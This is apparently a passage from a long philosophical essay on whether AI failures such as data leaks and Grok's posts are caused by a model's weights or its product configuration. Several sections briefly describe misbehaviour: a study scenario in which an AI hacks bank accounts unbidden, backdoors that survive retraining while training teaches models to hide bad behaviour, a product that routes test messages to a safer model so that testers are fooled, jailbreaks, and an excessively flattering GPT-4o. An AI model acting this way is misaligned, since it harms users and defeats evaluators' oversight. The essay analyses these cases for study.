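Suppose the shop has just added customer records to its prompt, which it hardly ever does, and is running the weights it has used all year. The probability is 0.05 for the prompt and 0.95 for the weights. The strength of the prompt is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.998, and the strength of the weights is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.098. If the shop instead keeps an old prompt that always contained the records and switches to a new model, the probabilities are swapped, so the weights have a strength of 0.998 and the prompt 0.098. The leak and its causal structure are the same in both cases, because the leak needs both factors.

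| Situation | Probability of prompt | Probability of weights | Strength of prompt | Strength of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required, new prompt | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| Both required, new weights | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.998 |
| Both required, both new | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Both required, neither new | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Either enough, new prompt | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

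When neither factor is new, or both are, the formula gives no reason to choose one over the other. An old leak that a shop finds in an old product is an example of the first case.

Gill and colleagues tested a prediction that the formula's inventors had not had in mind, that breaking a rule should raise a factor's causal rating more when the other factor breaks a rule too. They gave 1,000 people stories in which two characters, Sam and Brook, jointly caused a problem, such as leaving a library without copies of a new book. Breaking a rule raised Sam's rating by 2.75 points on a seven-point scale if Brook had also broken one, and by 2.30 points if not. When 3,000 people read stories about malfunctioning parts, including the two wires, the increases were 1.55 and 0.98 points.

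Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are far smaller than those in the table. In the table, making the weights unusual adds 0.855 to their strength if the prompt is also unusual (from 0.098 to 0.953) but only 0.045 if it is not (from 0.953 to 0.998). The table uses extreme probabilities, and nobody knows exactly how strength translates into points on a rating scale. The formula is therefore better at predicting which factor people will name than how strongly they will name it.

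The strengths in the third row of the table add up to about 1.9, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Gill and colleagues argue that people's ratings do not behave like shares either. When Sam breaks a rule, Brook's rating falls less if Brook has broken a rule too. If ratings were shares, Brook's would fall most in that case, because Brook would have to lose whatever Sam gained.

### Which standard of normality?

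The formula's result depends on where its probabilities come from, as the Grok incident shows. The deprecated instructions were in the prompt for 16 hours, or about 2% of a thirty-day period. If the same weights ran throughout, their probability is 1. The strength of the instructions is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 1 = 1, and the strength of the weights is 0 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.02. An engineer at xAI who compares the bot with itself on other days will name the instructions, as the company did.

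Suppose someone compares Grok with other companies' chatbots and, to use invented figures, one model in five would praise Hitler if given such instructions, while four in five bots on social networks have some instruction to match the tone of the thread. The strength of the weights as a cause is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and that of the instructions is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so this person will name the model as the cause.

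The two assume different causal fields, in Mackie's sense. Anyone who says "the model caused it" therefore implies both that the weights were causally relevant and that they were the unusual part. Whether they were unusual depends on the cases the speaker has in mind. This supports the moderate version of the incoherence claim, that the question needs a contrast.

Rules complicate this, because breaking a rule can make something count as abnormal however common it is. By any standard, the deprecated instructions should not have been in the prompt. Most people would also say that a chatbot should not praise Hitler whatever its instructions, and by that rule the weights were abnormal too. If both broke a rule, the third row of the table applies and the formula favours neither. That leaves the old question of how much bad instruction a model should withstand.

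### When either factor is enough

The formula gives the opposite result for the overdetermined leak, in which the address was both in the model's memory and in the customer record in the prompt. Here the more normal factor gets the higher strength. Removing the record would not prevent the leak, so N is 0. Including it is enough for a leak whatever else happens, so S is 1. The record's strength therefore equals P(F present). If the record was a recent addition with a probability of 0.05, its strength is 0.05, while the memorised address, with a probability of 0.95, has a strength of 0.95.

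People do seem to judge this way. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and Icard showed people animations of two balls rolling towards a third. Sometimes a blocker stopped one of the balls. When both balls were needed to push the third through a gate, people overwhelmingly named the ball that the blocker usually stopped as the cause. When one ball would have been enough but both got through, they named the one that usually got through.

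Engineers investigating a failure often start by asking what changed. That question suits a joint failure, where people would name the recent change as the cause. It can mislead when either factor alone was enough to cause the failure, because undoing the change would not fix it.

When there are more than two factors, people do not always choose the rarest as the cause. In an experiment by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. The chances of a coloured ball are 1 in 20, 10 in 20 and 19 in 20. When all three balls were coloured, people gave the highest causal rating to the draw from the second urn. Woodward's explanation is that they first settle on the pair of draws most likely to have produced the win, those from the second and third urns, and then choose the less likely of the two. The rarest event, the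 coloured ball from the first urn, was not needed for the win. Likewise, an odd sampling setting might be the rarest thing about a chatbot's configuration on the day of a leak, but people might not name it as the cause if a common prompt and a fairly common weakness in the model were enough to cause the leak without it.

The formula is also known to fail in one case. When both balls had to get through and the blockers stopped both, either blockage alone would have kept the third ball from the gate. The formula therefore predicts that people will name the ball that the blocker usually stopped, but people split evenly. Many AI failures have this form. A chatbot may fail to book a flight because the model misread the date and the booking tool was also down. If people judge such cases as they judged the balls, how common each fault is will not determine which one they name.

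### What selection might be for

Hitchcock and Knobe ask why it is useful to have a concept of the cause of a particular event, since we do not need one for prediction or rational deliberation. They take the influence of norms as a clue to the answer. Woodward asks more specifically why people select one factor as the cause. He argues that the patterns in these selections are too regular for Lewis's dismissal to be right, and that they often make sense as answers to practical questions.

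One such question is where it would be best to intervene in future cases. In the joint leak with the rare prompt, someone who wants to reproduce the leak on a test server can count on the weights being there already, so they need to add the customer record. Someone who wants to prevent the leak could change either factor. Intervening on the rare factor is therefore better for reproducing the leak and no worse for preventing it. If either factor alone is enough to cause a leak, intervening on the common factor is better for prevention, because it would otherwise keep causing leaks, and no worse for producing one. This fits the reversal in people's judgements.

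The argument for the joint leak is a little forced, because it relies on someone wanting to cause the leak, and most people who ask what caused a leak want to prevent the next one. It also leaves out how hard each factor is to change. Woodward notes that lightning is rare but hard to do anything about, and that if we take "best intervention" literally, which one is best ought to depend on how easily we can carry it out. An operator can usually edit a prompt far more quickly than a developer can retrain a model, which is a separate reason to name the prompt, regardless of whether the prompt or the model is the rare factor.

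Another rationale, which Woodward credits to Patricia Cheng, is that people select a cause by guessing which factor produced the effect. Suppose a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases could produce. Without further tests, a doctor would attribute them to the more common disease. The formula also ranks the more common factor higher when either factor is enough, because each factor's strength is then its probability. This reasoning fits a joint failure less well, because neither factor could have produced it alone. Woodward suggests that people may instead ask what would most likely explain the *absence* of a leak. The absence of either factor would explain it, and the rarer factor is more often absent.

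These purposes usually lead people to name the same factor, but Woodward describes a case where they may not. Malnutrition usually kills in combination with an infection, and many different infections can have this effect. In any one death the particular infection is the rarer factor, so the formula picks it out, and most death certificates name it. But strengthening the patient's immune system would be a better way to prevent the death than guarding against each infection separately. Woodward thinks there is good reason to name the malnutrition, even if people name the infection. He calls such a cause *robust*, meaning that it continues to produce its effect across many changes in the other conditions.

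A model that goes along with almost any bad instruction resembles the malnourished patient. Each incident has its own unusual prompt, and investigators will name that prompt as the cause every time. Someone looking at twenty incidents together may reasonably name the weights, because fixing one prompt does nothing about the next. But the comparison depends on evidence that many different prompts trigger the failure. A single incident doesn't provide that evidence, and xAI's published ablations covered one set of instructions.

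Woodward does not think that all causal judgements work like this. In the case of Suzy and Billy, people's verdict does not depend on which of them throws rocks more often. In forthcoming experiments that he cites, people gave the highest possible rating to the first of two causes and zero to the one that arrived too late. The same should hold for the stock reply that arrived before the model's, however unusual either was. Norms affect judgements when people choose among several factors that have already passed the test of relevance.

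### Blame and silly rules

Another explanation of the pen case, which psychologists call the bias view, is that people dislike the professor's behaviour, want to blame him, and then exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame. Güver and Kneer (2025) tested this in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* using rules that had nothing to do with the harm.

In one of their stories, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette, ignites and injures several people. One group of participants read nothing about rules, and a second read that the festival had banned smoking. A third read that the festival did not allow people to go topless and that Mark had come in his underwear. The fourth read that the organisers had asked everyone to wear a green cap for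 a world record attempt and that Mark had decided not to.

The 195 participants in the final sample rated Mark 1.01 standard deviations higher as a cause when he broke the smoking ban. Breaking the dress code also raised his rating, by 0.63 standard deviations, and refusing the green cap raised it by 0.45, even though a cap would not have kept the powder from igniting. In a second story, in which sparks from a builder's saw set fire to bags of rubbish, failing to tie the bags with a special sailor's knot raised the rating by 0.89.

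Güver and Kneer then showed other participants two versions of a story side by side, one with a broken rule and one without. The effect of the green cap fell to 0.04 and that of the sailor's knot to 0.13, neither statistically significant. When people could see that the silly rule was the only difference, most rated the two cases identically. Güver and Kneer conclude that the original effect was a bias. They also found, by statistical analysis, that the rules affected causal ratings only through their effect on blame.

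This result is a problem for both Hitchcock and Knobe's account and the formula. If people imagine Mark obeying the rule about caps, the accident still happens, so imagining that alternative should not raise his rating. But the bias view does not explain all the findings either. The effect of the *relevant* rules also shrank when people compared the versions, but it remained at 0.70 standard deviations for the smoking ban and 0.79 for a rule against leaving things near the entrance. Blame also cannot explain the results for the rolling balls, since people do not blame balls. Güver and Kneer studied only people who break rules, not unusual events or malfunctioning parts. Normality therefore probably influences selection with or without blame, and blame probably distorts it further when there is someone to blame.

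An AI failure usually involves someone to blame, such as the engineer who edited a prompt or an executive whom people already dislike. xAI attributed Grok's posts about "white genocide" in May 2025 to an unauthorised edit. The lack of authorisation matters causally if a review would have stopped the edit. If reviewers would have approved it, the same instruction would have produced the same posts, and the missing permission is causally irrelevant. Güver and Kneer's comparison suggests that anyone about to name a cause can test their judgement by describing the same failure without the broken rule and seeing whether the judgement changes.

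### How people judge an AI and its parts

Most of these experiments concern people, wires and balls. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which an AI system takes part in the harm. In the basic story, a user asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants from the United Kingdom and the United States rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100. They also rated blame, foreseeability, and how likely the harm would have been without each party.

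| Study | People analysed | What the story said | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | User sets only the goal | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| 2 | About 160 in three groups | User orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| | | User sets only the goal | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| | | AI chooses both goal and means | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
| 3 | 160 in two groups | AI orders the human to hack | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
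| | | AI sets only the goal, human hacks | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| 4 | 159 in two groups | User orders the hack | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| | | User sets only the goal | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 160 in two groups | User orders the hack | 88.7 | Language model 51.8, agentic tool 56.7 | – |
| | | User sets only the goal | 25.0 | Language model 68.7, agentic tool 78.4 | – |

The first two studies fit Hart and Honoré's emphasis on voluntary acts. People named the user as the cause when the user ordered the hack, even though the AI carried it out and was closer to the harm, but they named the AI when the user only asked for money. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference.

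Study 3 reversed the roles: the AI gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank. A human who carried out an order to hack received 84.4, against 62.2 for an AI that carried out the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people regard a human as free to refuse and an AI as more like a mechanism that passes on the user's decision. If so, public judgements about a model that obeys a bad instruction may depend on how free people think the model was to refuse. A company could influence that belief by describing its model as a tool or as something with values of its own.

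In Study 4, the developer had either released the system even though tests showed that it could suggest attacks on banks, or failed to test it properly. People gave the developer ratings of 77.9 and 81.8, about as high as those of the highest-rated party in the earlier studies. In the version where the user only asks for money, the developer's rating was higher than the AI's 73.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. These participants were willing to trace the outcome past the AI's own "decision" to a company that had not checked its product.

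Study 5 comes closest to the division between model and product. It split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which retrieved the passwords and moved the money. When the user set only the goal, participants rated the tool 78.4 for causality and the language model 68.7, a modest but statistically significant difference. Yet the same people saw the two as roughly equal but-for causes. They put the likelihood of the harm at 20.7 out of 100 without the tool and 24.1 without the language model, a difference that was not significant.

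The contrast is sharper when the user ordered the hack. Participants put the likelihood of the harm at about 20 no matter which of the three parties was missing. But they rated the user at 88.7 for causality, compared with 51.8 for the language model and 56.7 for the tool. A court that asked them only the but-for question would not have learned which party they considered the main cause.

Splitting the AI into two components also appeared to lower the user's causal responsibility rating. Where Henry only asked for money, his rating was 50.9 in Study 2, with a single AI, and 25.0 in Study 5, with two components. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread causal responsibility over the components and leave less for the human. That would be troubling, because a company could make its customers or itself look less responsible by drawing a more detailed diagram. But the studies were run separately,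 and their stories differed. Participants in Study 2 read that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign, while those in Studies 1 and 5 did not. Henry's rating in Study 1 was 42.2. Using that as the baseline still leaves a large drop to 25.0, but it shrinks the effect of adding a developer in Study 4 from about 13 points to 4.

Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI into two components lowered its own rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but the lower figure is for the language model alone. The two components average about 73.5, which makes the drop about 6 points rather than 10.8.

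None of the five studies compared a model's weights with a system prompt as causes. The agentic tool is part of the configuration, but it differs from a prompt in ways that probably matter. The tool acted last, and people often see whatever is closest to the harm as more of a cause. A system prompt comes before the weights do anything, so people judging by closeness would be more likely to name the weights. The story also said that the tool acted "autonomously", a word that doesn't fit a system prompt.

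The difference between ordering a hack and setting a goal suggests that people may name the prompt as the cause when it dictates the harmful content, as xAI said the May 2025 edit did. They may name the model when the prompt sets only a manner of responding, as the three lines from July did. None of these studies asked people to judge such a case. A direct test would describe the same leak and the same two necessary factors to everyone, tell half of them that the prompt was new and the other half that the model was new, and ask both groups how much each factor caused the leak.

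## Is a latent disposition a different kind of cause from a trigger?

When a stone breaks a window, people can say that the stone broke it or that the glass was fragile. The stone is a trigger, which acts at a particular moment, while the fragility is a latent disposition, which the glass has had since it was made. Musk blamed a disposition when he called Grok "too compliant", while xAI blamed a trigger.

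The experiments on causal selection treated the candidate causes as the same kind of factor, differing mainly in how normal they were. But perhaps the weights supply a disposition and the configuration supplies the trigger. "The model failed" and "the product failed" would then name different kinds of cause, and the division between model and product would no longer depend on what the speaker finds unusual.

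### Finks and masks

On the *simple conditional analysis*, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if exposed to it. A glass, for example, is fragile if it would break when struck. Ryle, Goodman and Quine endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). It suits chatbots well because testers learn what a model is disposed to do by sending it messages and reading the replies.

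The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample in a device he called an electro-fink, which is attached to a live wire and cuts the current the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live while nobody tests it, but it would not conduct if someone did. In *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997), David Lewis remarked that a fast circuit breaker does much the same. He also imagined a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass and will toughen it with a spell if anything strikes it. The glass would not break, yet Lewis thought it was fragile because it was identical to every other glass from the same production line.

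A deployed model's weights stay the same while the model answers, so they can't be finkish in this way, but a product can. Suppose the shop's serving code passes every message that mentions an address to a second, more cautious model. The product then swaps out its leaky weights when someone tests for a leak, so a tester who sees only refusals learns nothing about the first model.

A *mask* leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. The usual example is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, which would not break if struck, although its structure has not changed. If the shop adds a line to its system prompt forbidding the model to give customer details to strangers, and the leaks stop, it is natural to say that the weights are as disposed to leak as before and that the line masks this. That description is useful to the shop because it implies that the leaks may return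 if someone deletes the line or if another business runs the same weights without it.

However, packing material absorbs the blow, and would do so for any glass. A safety line in the system prompt works only because training also disposed the model to obey system prompts. It prevents the leak by triggering that other disposition. A filter that deletes addresses from finished replies is closer to packing material, since it would work on any model's output.

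It is also unclear which disposition is being masked. Packing is added to a glass, but a model has no natural, unconfigured state. Someone could equally say that a carefully trained model is disposed to refuse strangers, and that a prompt line such as "share whatever people ask for" masks that disposition. Whether a line counts as a mask or a trigger depends on which prompt one starts from.

Lewis suspected that disputes about masks may only be between "styles of book-keeping". One person says that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that an antidote masks this disposition. Another says that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it *without* an antidote. Both expect the same deaths, just as someone who says "the weights are leaky, but the prompt masks it" expects the same leaks in every conversation as someone who says "the weights leak only under prompts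 without the safety line". The first description of the weights sounds like a defect in the model and the second like a condition for using it safely, which may be why a shop and its supplier would choose different wordings.

The opposite problem is a *mimicker*, which makes a thing seem to have a disposition that it lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. Calling the dish fragile would be misleading at best. A cautious model can seem prone to leaking data in the same way. It might refuse the stranger but mention an order number, and a tool that expands order numbers into full records might then add the address below the reply.

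Lewis thought that the answer in such cases depends on the word used. "Fragile" implies that the thing breaks by the usual direct process, but "lethal" doesn't require a direct process, since we call HIV lethal although it kills by leaving people open to other infections. People use "unsafe model" in both ways. Some mean that the model's own replies do the harm, while others also count what ordinary tools are likely to do with those replies.

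### Does the disposition do any of the causing?

A character in a Molière play explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". "The model leaked because it is disposed to leak" may seem equally empty. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued in 1982 that dispositions do not cause anything. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, has three steps:

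- Every disposition has a *causal basis*, a property that together with the stimulus is enough to produce the response. The basis of a glass's fragility is something in its molecular structure.
- The disposition is not the same thing as its basis, because different objects can be fragile for different reasons. Some have an irregular atomic structure and others have weak bonds between their molecules.
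- The basis and the blow fully explain the breaking, which leaves nothing for the fragility itself to do.

In a language model, the weights are the basis of a disposition rather than the disposition itself, since two companies' models can both be leaky with quite different weights. The definition also allows for random sampling. For a disposition that shows only some of the time, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson require the basis and the stimulus to be enough to fix the chance of the response, and a model's weights and input text fix the probability of every possible next token.

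If the argument succeeds, leakiness causes nothing, but the weights still do, so the argument doesn't support treating the model as mere background. Many philosophers also reject its conclusion. David Armstrong identified each disposition with its basis, so that fragility causes whatever the molecular structure causes. Lewis suggested that a single event can be the having of both the disposition and its basis. He held that the striking and the basis jointly cause the breaking, and he did not use "cause" in a different sense for each. Lawyers deal with the same combination of trigger and disposition when a light blow badly injures someone with an unusually thin skull.

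If only events can be causes, a model's weights cannot be a cause, because numbers sitting unchanged in a file are not an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a problem with restricting causes to events. Anna's failure to water her plant seems to be a cause of its death, but a failure to do something is hardly an event. Some philosophers therefore take causes to be facts, and causal modellers such as Halpern take them to be values of variables. The weights can count as a cause on either view. Even if only events can be causes, the training run was an event, and it gave the weights their values.

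The joke about opium is also a little unfair to Musk. Calling Grok "too compliant" does more than restate that it produced those posts. It implies that the posts came from the model's own output, not from a faulty tool, and that other prompts would also cause trouble.

### What has the disposition?

Lewis held that a thing's dispositions depend only on what the thing is like in itself, given the laws of nature. His example was Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whom nobody dares to bother because he has a very big brother. Lewis did not want to say that Willie has a dangerous disposition, because the disposition belongs to his brother.

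Other philosophers think that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that his key could lose its disposition to open his front door if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself would not change. Jennifer McKitrick argues that there are many such *extrinsic* dispositions, including weight, vulnerability and visibility. The usual reply is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and that it still is.

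The leak fits both descriptions. The disposition to reveal this shop's customers' addresses is extrinsic to the weights. A hospital's copy of the same weights lacks it, and the shop's copy loses it when someone removes the records from the prompt. Every copy, however, has the disposition to share whatever the prompt contains. Both dispositions exist, but "the chatbot is disposed to leak" doesn't specify which one is meant. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes a related point about the word "it" in such sentences, since a model, a retrieval system, a database and a cloud service may jointly produce what sounds like one speaker.

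Dispositions can also come in pairs. Lewis gives the example of a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if the two came together. We can say that he is disposed to respond to the disc, that the disc is disposed to affect him, or that the two together are disposed to produce the sensation. Lewis thought it does not matter which we say in a simple case like this. A prompt can therefore have dispositions too. If a jailbreak (a message written to get around a model's training) works on models from five companies, it is disposed to draw out forbidden answers just as much as the models are disposed to give them. So having dispositions does not distinguish the weights from the configuration.

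Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts, filters and sampling settings as background conditions. They call this choice "largely conventional" and defend it on the grounds that evaluators vary the prompt but keep the parameters, and that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test of a model may count as part of the model.

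By that rule, a safety prompt that no evaluator can remove belongs to the model. An outsider who can test Grok only through X would therefore draw the boundary between model and product differently from an engineer at xAI. The rule is reasonable for deciding what an evaluation measures, but it would be an odd way to settle who is at fault, because a company could make the prompt count as part of the model by refusing to let anyone change it.

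Harding and Sharadin also separate competence from performance. An expert on Ming vases is still an expert in a badly lit room, and a model may keep a capability that a poor prompt fails to bring out. But capabilities alone don't distinguish models that tend to leak private information from those that don't. Nearly every language model can repeat an address from its prompt, but only some tend to give it to strangers. Evaluators often call such a tendency a *propensity*. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, notes that the dictionary meaning of "propensity" implies voluntary or spontaneous behaviour. "Disposition" doesn't imply this, since even a glass can be disposed to break.

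### Strength as a proportion

One glass can be more fragile than another, but the simple conditional analysis allows only for fragile and not fragile. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman addressed this in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). They imagined a concrete block that withstands almost anything but would shatter if it fell on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. Nobody would call this block fragile. They proposed that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances if it would do so in a *suitable proportion* of the specific cases those circumstances cover. One thing is more strongly disposed than another if it would respond that way in a greater proportion of those cases.

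This account seems well suited to language models, which engineers can run under thousands of configurations. It also handles finks and masks, because a glass that would survive in its packing would still break in most of the other cases. For a model that samples at random, a case has to include the seed as well as the prompt and the message. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues for similar reasons that each case should be completely specific, down to how any chance event turns out.

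The difficulty is deciding which cases to count. Suppose the shop is choosing between two models. Model A follows instructions closely. Model B often fails to follow them but is fairly cautious without being instructed to be.

| What the prompt says about customer records | Model A leaks | Model B leaks | Share of prompts in actual shops | Share of prompts in a stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
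| Forbids sharing them | 1% | 10% | 90% | One third |
| Says nothing | 40% | 10% | 8% | One third |
| Orders the model to share them | 95% | 20% | 2% | One third |
| **Overall, in actual shops** | **6.0%** | **10.2%** | | |
| **Overall, in the stress test** | **45.3%** | **13.3%** | | |

Model A is less disposed to leak than the other model if we count each kind of prompt in proportion to how often shops use it, but more than three times as disposed to leak if we count the three kinds equally. Both results are correct, and each depends on the mix of prompts as well as the model's weights. But if one model leaked more than the other under every prompt, we could call it the leakier model without specifying the mix, because no mix could reverse the order.

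Counting every possible prompt equally would not help, because almost all of them are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Vetter makes the same point about ordinary objects. A typical fragile thing might break in 70% of the cases in which it is dropped, but in fewer than 1% of all the situations it could be in, since in most of those it is sitting in a cupboard. She asks what a "suitable" proportion could mean if it covers both figures. She suggests defining a disposition by its response alone, so that calling something fragile means roughly that it *can* break, without naming a stimulus.

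The proportional account handles backdoors badly, and they are the case safety researchers worry about most. A *backdoor* is a behavior that training has tied to a rare trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which backdoors survived several kinds of further training, and in which training against the bad behavior could teach a model to hide it. Because such a model misbehaves in a tiny proportion of cases, by Manley and Wasserman's standard it resembles the concrete block and is not disposed to misbehave, although many people would call it a perfect example of a latent disposition. One can restore the ordinary verdict by considering only cases where the phrase appears, since the model is strongly disposed to misbehave in those, but a tester has to know the phrase to do that.

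Another option is to define the trait by what is inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to define having a capability. Under the first, a model has a capability if it reliably shows it on a specified set of inputs. Under the second, the model has the capability if it contains a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task, whether or not the circuit is active. The first resembles Manley and Wasserman's proportion. The second resembles a causal basis, which a backdoored model has even when its trigger is absent.

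Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to reduce the dependence on the choice of cases. They object that a single propensity score is sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark. Their method places the model at a point *p* on a scale, such as risk aversion, and gives each task a band from *l* to *u* within which a model is likely to succeed. One of their tasks offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, and both a reckless model and an overcautious one would miss it. The probability of success is proportional to

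σ(a(p − l)) × σ(a(u − p)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and *a* sets how steep the edges of the band are. The first factor is small if the model has too little of the trait and the second is small if it has too much. The method then finds the *p* that best fits the model's successes and failures.

Values of *p* estimated from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, so *p* describes more than the benchmark. But Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also incited models towards one end of a scale or the other and measured how far *p* moved. If incitement can move *p* while the model stays the same, then *p* describes the model together with whatever incited it.

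### The mouse and the cursor

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes looks like a better match for the division between model and product. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) gives the example of a computer user who moves the mouse and sees the cursor move. Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause*, which comes before the effect and is regularly followed by it. The hardware and programming are *structuring causes*, which explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, say, turning off the screen.

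In the shop's leak, the stranger's question is the trigger. Training is a structuring cause because it shaped the weights so that the model answers questions like this one. Before the stranger arrived, an engineer put the customer record into the system prompt, which also helped make the question cause a leak, so that act is also a structuring cause. Dretske's distinction therefore separates the user's message from the product, but it doesn't separate the product's weights from its configuration.

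The configuration can supply triggers as well as standing conditions. For example, a search tool may fetch a web page in the middle of a conversation, and a sentence on that page may set off a bad reply.

Which cause counts as the trigger also depends on the effect we want to explain. If we ask why Grok wrote a particular post on the afternoon of 8 July, the trigger was a user's message, and the deprecated instructions had been a standing condition since the night before. If we ask why the whole run of posts began, the trigger was the code update that added the instructions. A change to the weights can also be the trigger, as in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o and the chatbot became excessively flattering.

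Dretske's terms have also been applied to the dispute over genetic causation. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that heritability figures rarely reveal genetic causation, because they could change if the environment did. The philosopher Neven Sesardic replied that a cause that operates only in certain environments is still a cause. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that Sesardic was discussing triggering causes and Lewontin structuring causes.

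Oftedal says that she does not use the terms "triggering cause" and "structuring cause" exactly as Dretske does. In her usage, the triggering cause is whatever the investigator asks about, and structuring causes are the relevant conditions that the investigator treats as normal. Heritability studies ask about genetic differences, so those are the triggering causes, and the environments in which people grow up are among the structuring causes. One might expect the reverse, with genes as the structuring causes because people carry them from birth, and events in the environment as the triggers.

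On this version, the weights and the configuration can swap roles without any change to the product, depending on which one the investigator varies. This makes Oftedal's distinction very close to Mackie's causal field, which also gives neither factor a permanent role.

She also agrees with Sesardic that a local study can find causes, and with Lewontin that high heritability does not show that better schooling would be useless. Similarly, a laboratory that finds large differences between models under one prompt has shown that the weights matter with that prompt, but not that a better prompt would fail to fix the problem.

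### Moving an instruction into the weights

Suppose the shop's prompt contains the line "answer every question about an order promptly and in full", and the line leads the model to give a stranger an address. The shop then trains the model on thousands of replies that it wrote under this line, and deletes the line. The new model gives strangers the same addresses. If *i* is the instruction and θ′ stands for the new weights, then in the notation used for the model's replies

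P(y | θ, c + i, u) ≈ P(y | θ′, c, u).

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) as two ways to narrow the range of text a pretrained model produces. If an engineer fine-tunes a model to behave as it did when given a certain prompt, what looked like the trigger becomes part of the disposition. If triggers and dispositions were different kinds of cause, the engineer could change one kind into the other without users noticing.

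Training can also determine what later counts as a trigger. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on examples that displayed particular character traits. This made the models misbehave more strongly, and across a wider range of tasks, than training on incorrect advice did. Both triggers planted during training and prompts that asked for a matching persona could then activate the traits. A persona prompt looks harmless in a model without that training, so the text of a prompt alone doesn't show whether it is a trigger.

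The two versions of the shop's chatbot still differ in ways that an engineer can check. They behave approximately alike only on messages and prompts like those in the training examples. Under a new prompt that urges caution, the original weights might refuse the stranger, while the retrained weights might go on sharing. Removing the habit from the weights also requires further training, which the backdoor experiments suggest can fail unnoticed. So at any given time there is a fact about where the instruction is stored, and someone can find out by running the weights without the instruction in the prompt. This counts against the radical version of the incoherence claim, even though the exchange also shows that neither location involves a special kind of causation.

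### What goes with the weights

The best argument for the distinction is that every product built on the model shares a disposition in the weights, whereas only the shop uses the shop's prompt. When a company rents out a model, every customer gets the same weights, and identical copies respond with the same probabilities to the same input. The disposition can therefore cause failures in hospitals and banks whose engineers have never seen the shop's prompt, and only the developer can correct it for all of them.

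Weights also differ in how much their failures depend on the configuration. Some would leak a customer record under almost any prompt that contained one, and others only under an explicit order. Weights of the first kind are robust causes in Woodward's sense, and calling their leaks a failure of the model gives other customers useful information. When the leak depends on an explicit order, other customers mainly need to know about the order.

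None of this requires the weights to be a special kind of cause, because a prompt can have the same features. Some prompts would draw a leak from almost any model. If a software company sold one prompt template to thousands of shops that rent their models from different developers, a bad line in the template would affect more shops than a flaw in any one model. A flaw in the weights is now more likely than a flaw in a prompt to matter elsewhere, because a popular model runs under many thousands of prompts, while most prompts run with only one or two models. That depends on how companies sell AI and could change.

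## What do tests that vary the model and the configuration separately show?

Engineers have to run a model's weights under other configurations to find out whether a failure would recur in other products that use the same model. Finding out whether another model would have avoided the failure requires running that model's weights under the original configuration. Published accounts of incidents often cover only the first comparison.

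### The crossed design

A *crossed design* varies both the model and the configuration. In the simplest version, an engineer takes two sets of weights and two configurations and runs all four combinations many times. Suppose the shop suspects that the leak comes from the line in its prompt telling the chatbot to answer every question about an order promptly and in full. It tests its own model and a rival's, each with and without the line, and counts how often the chatbot gives a stranger an address. The figures are invented.

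| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | 0.5% | 2% |
| Shop's model | 2% | 8% |

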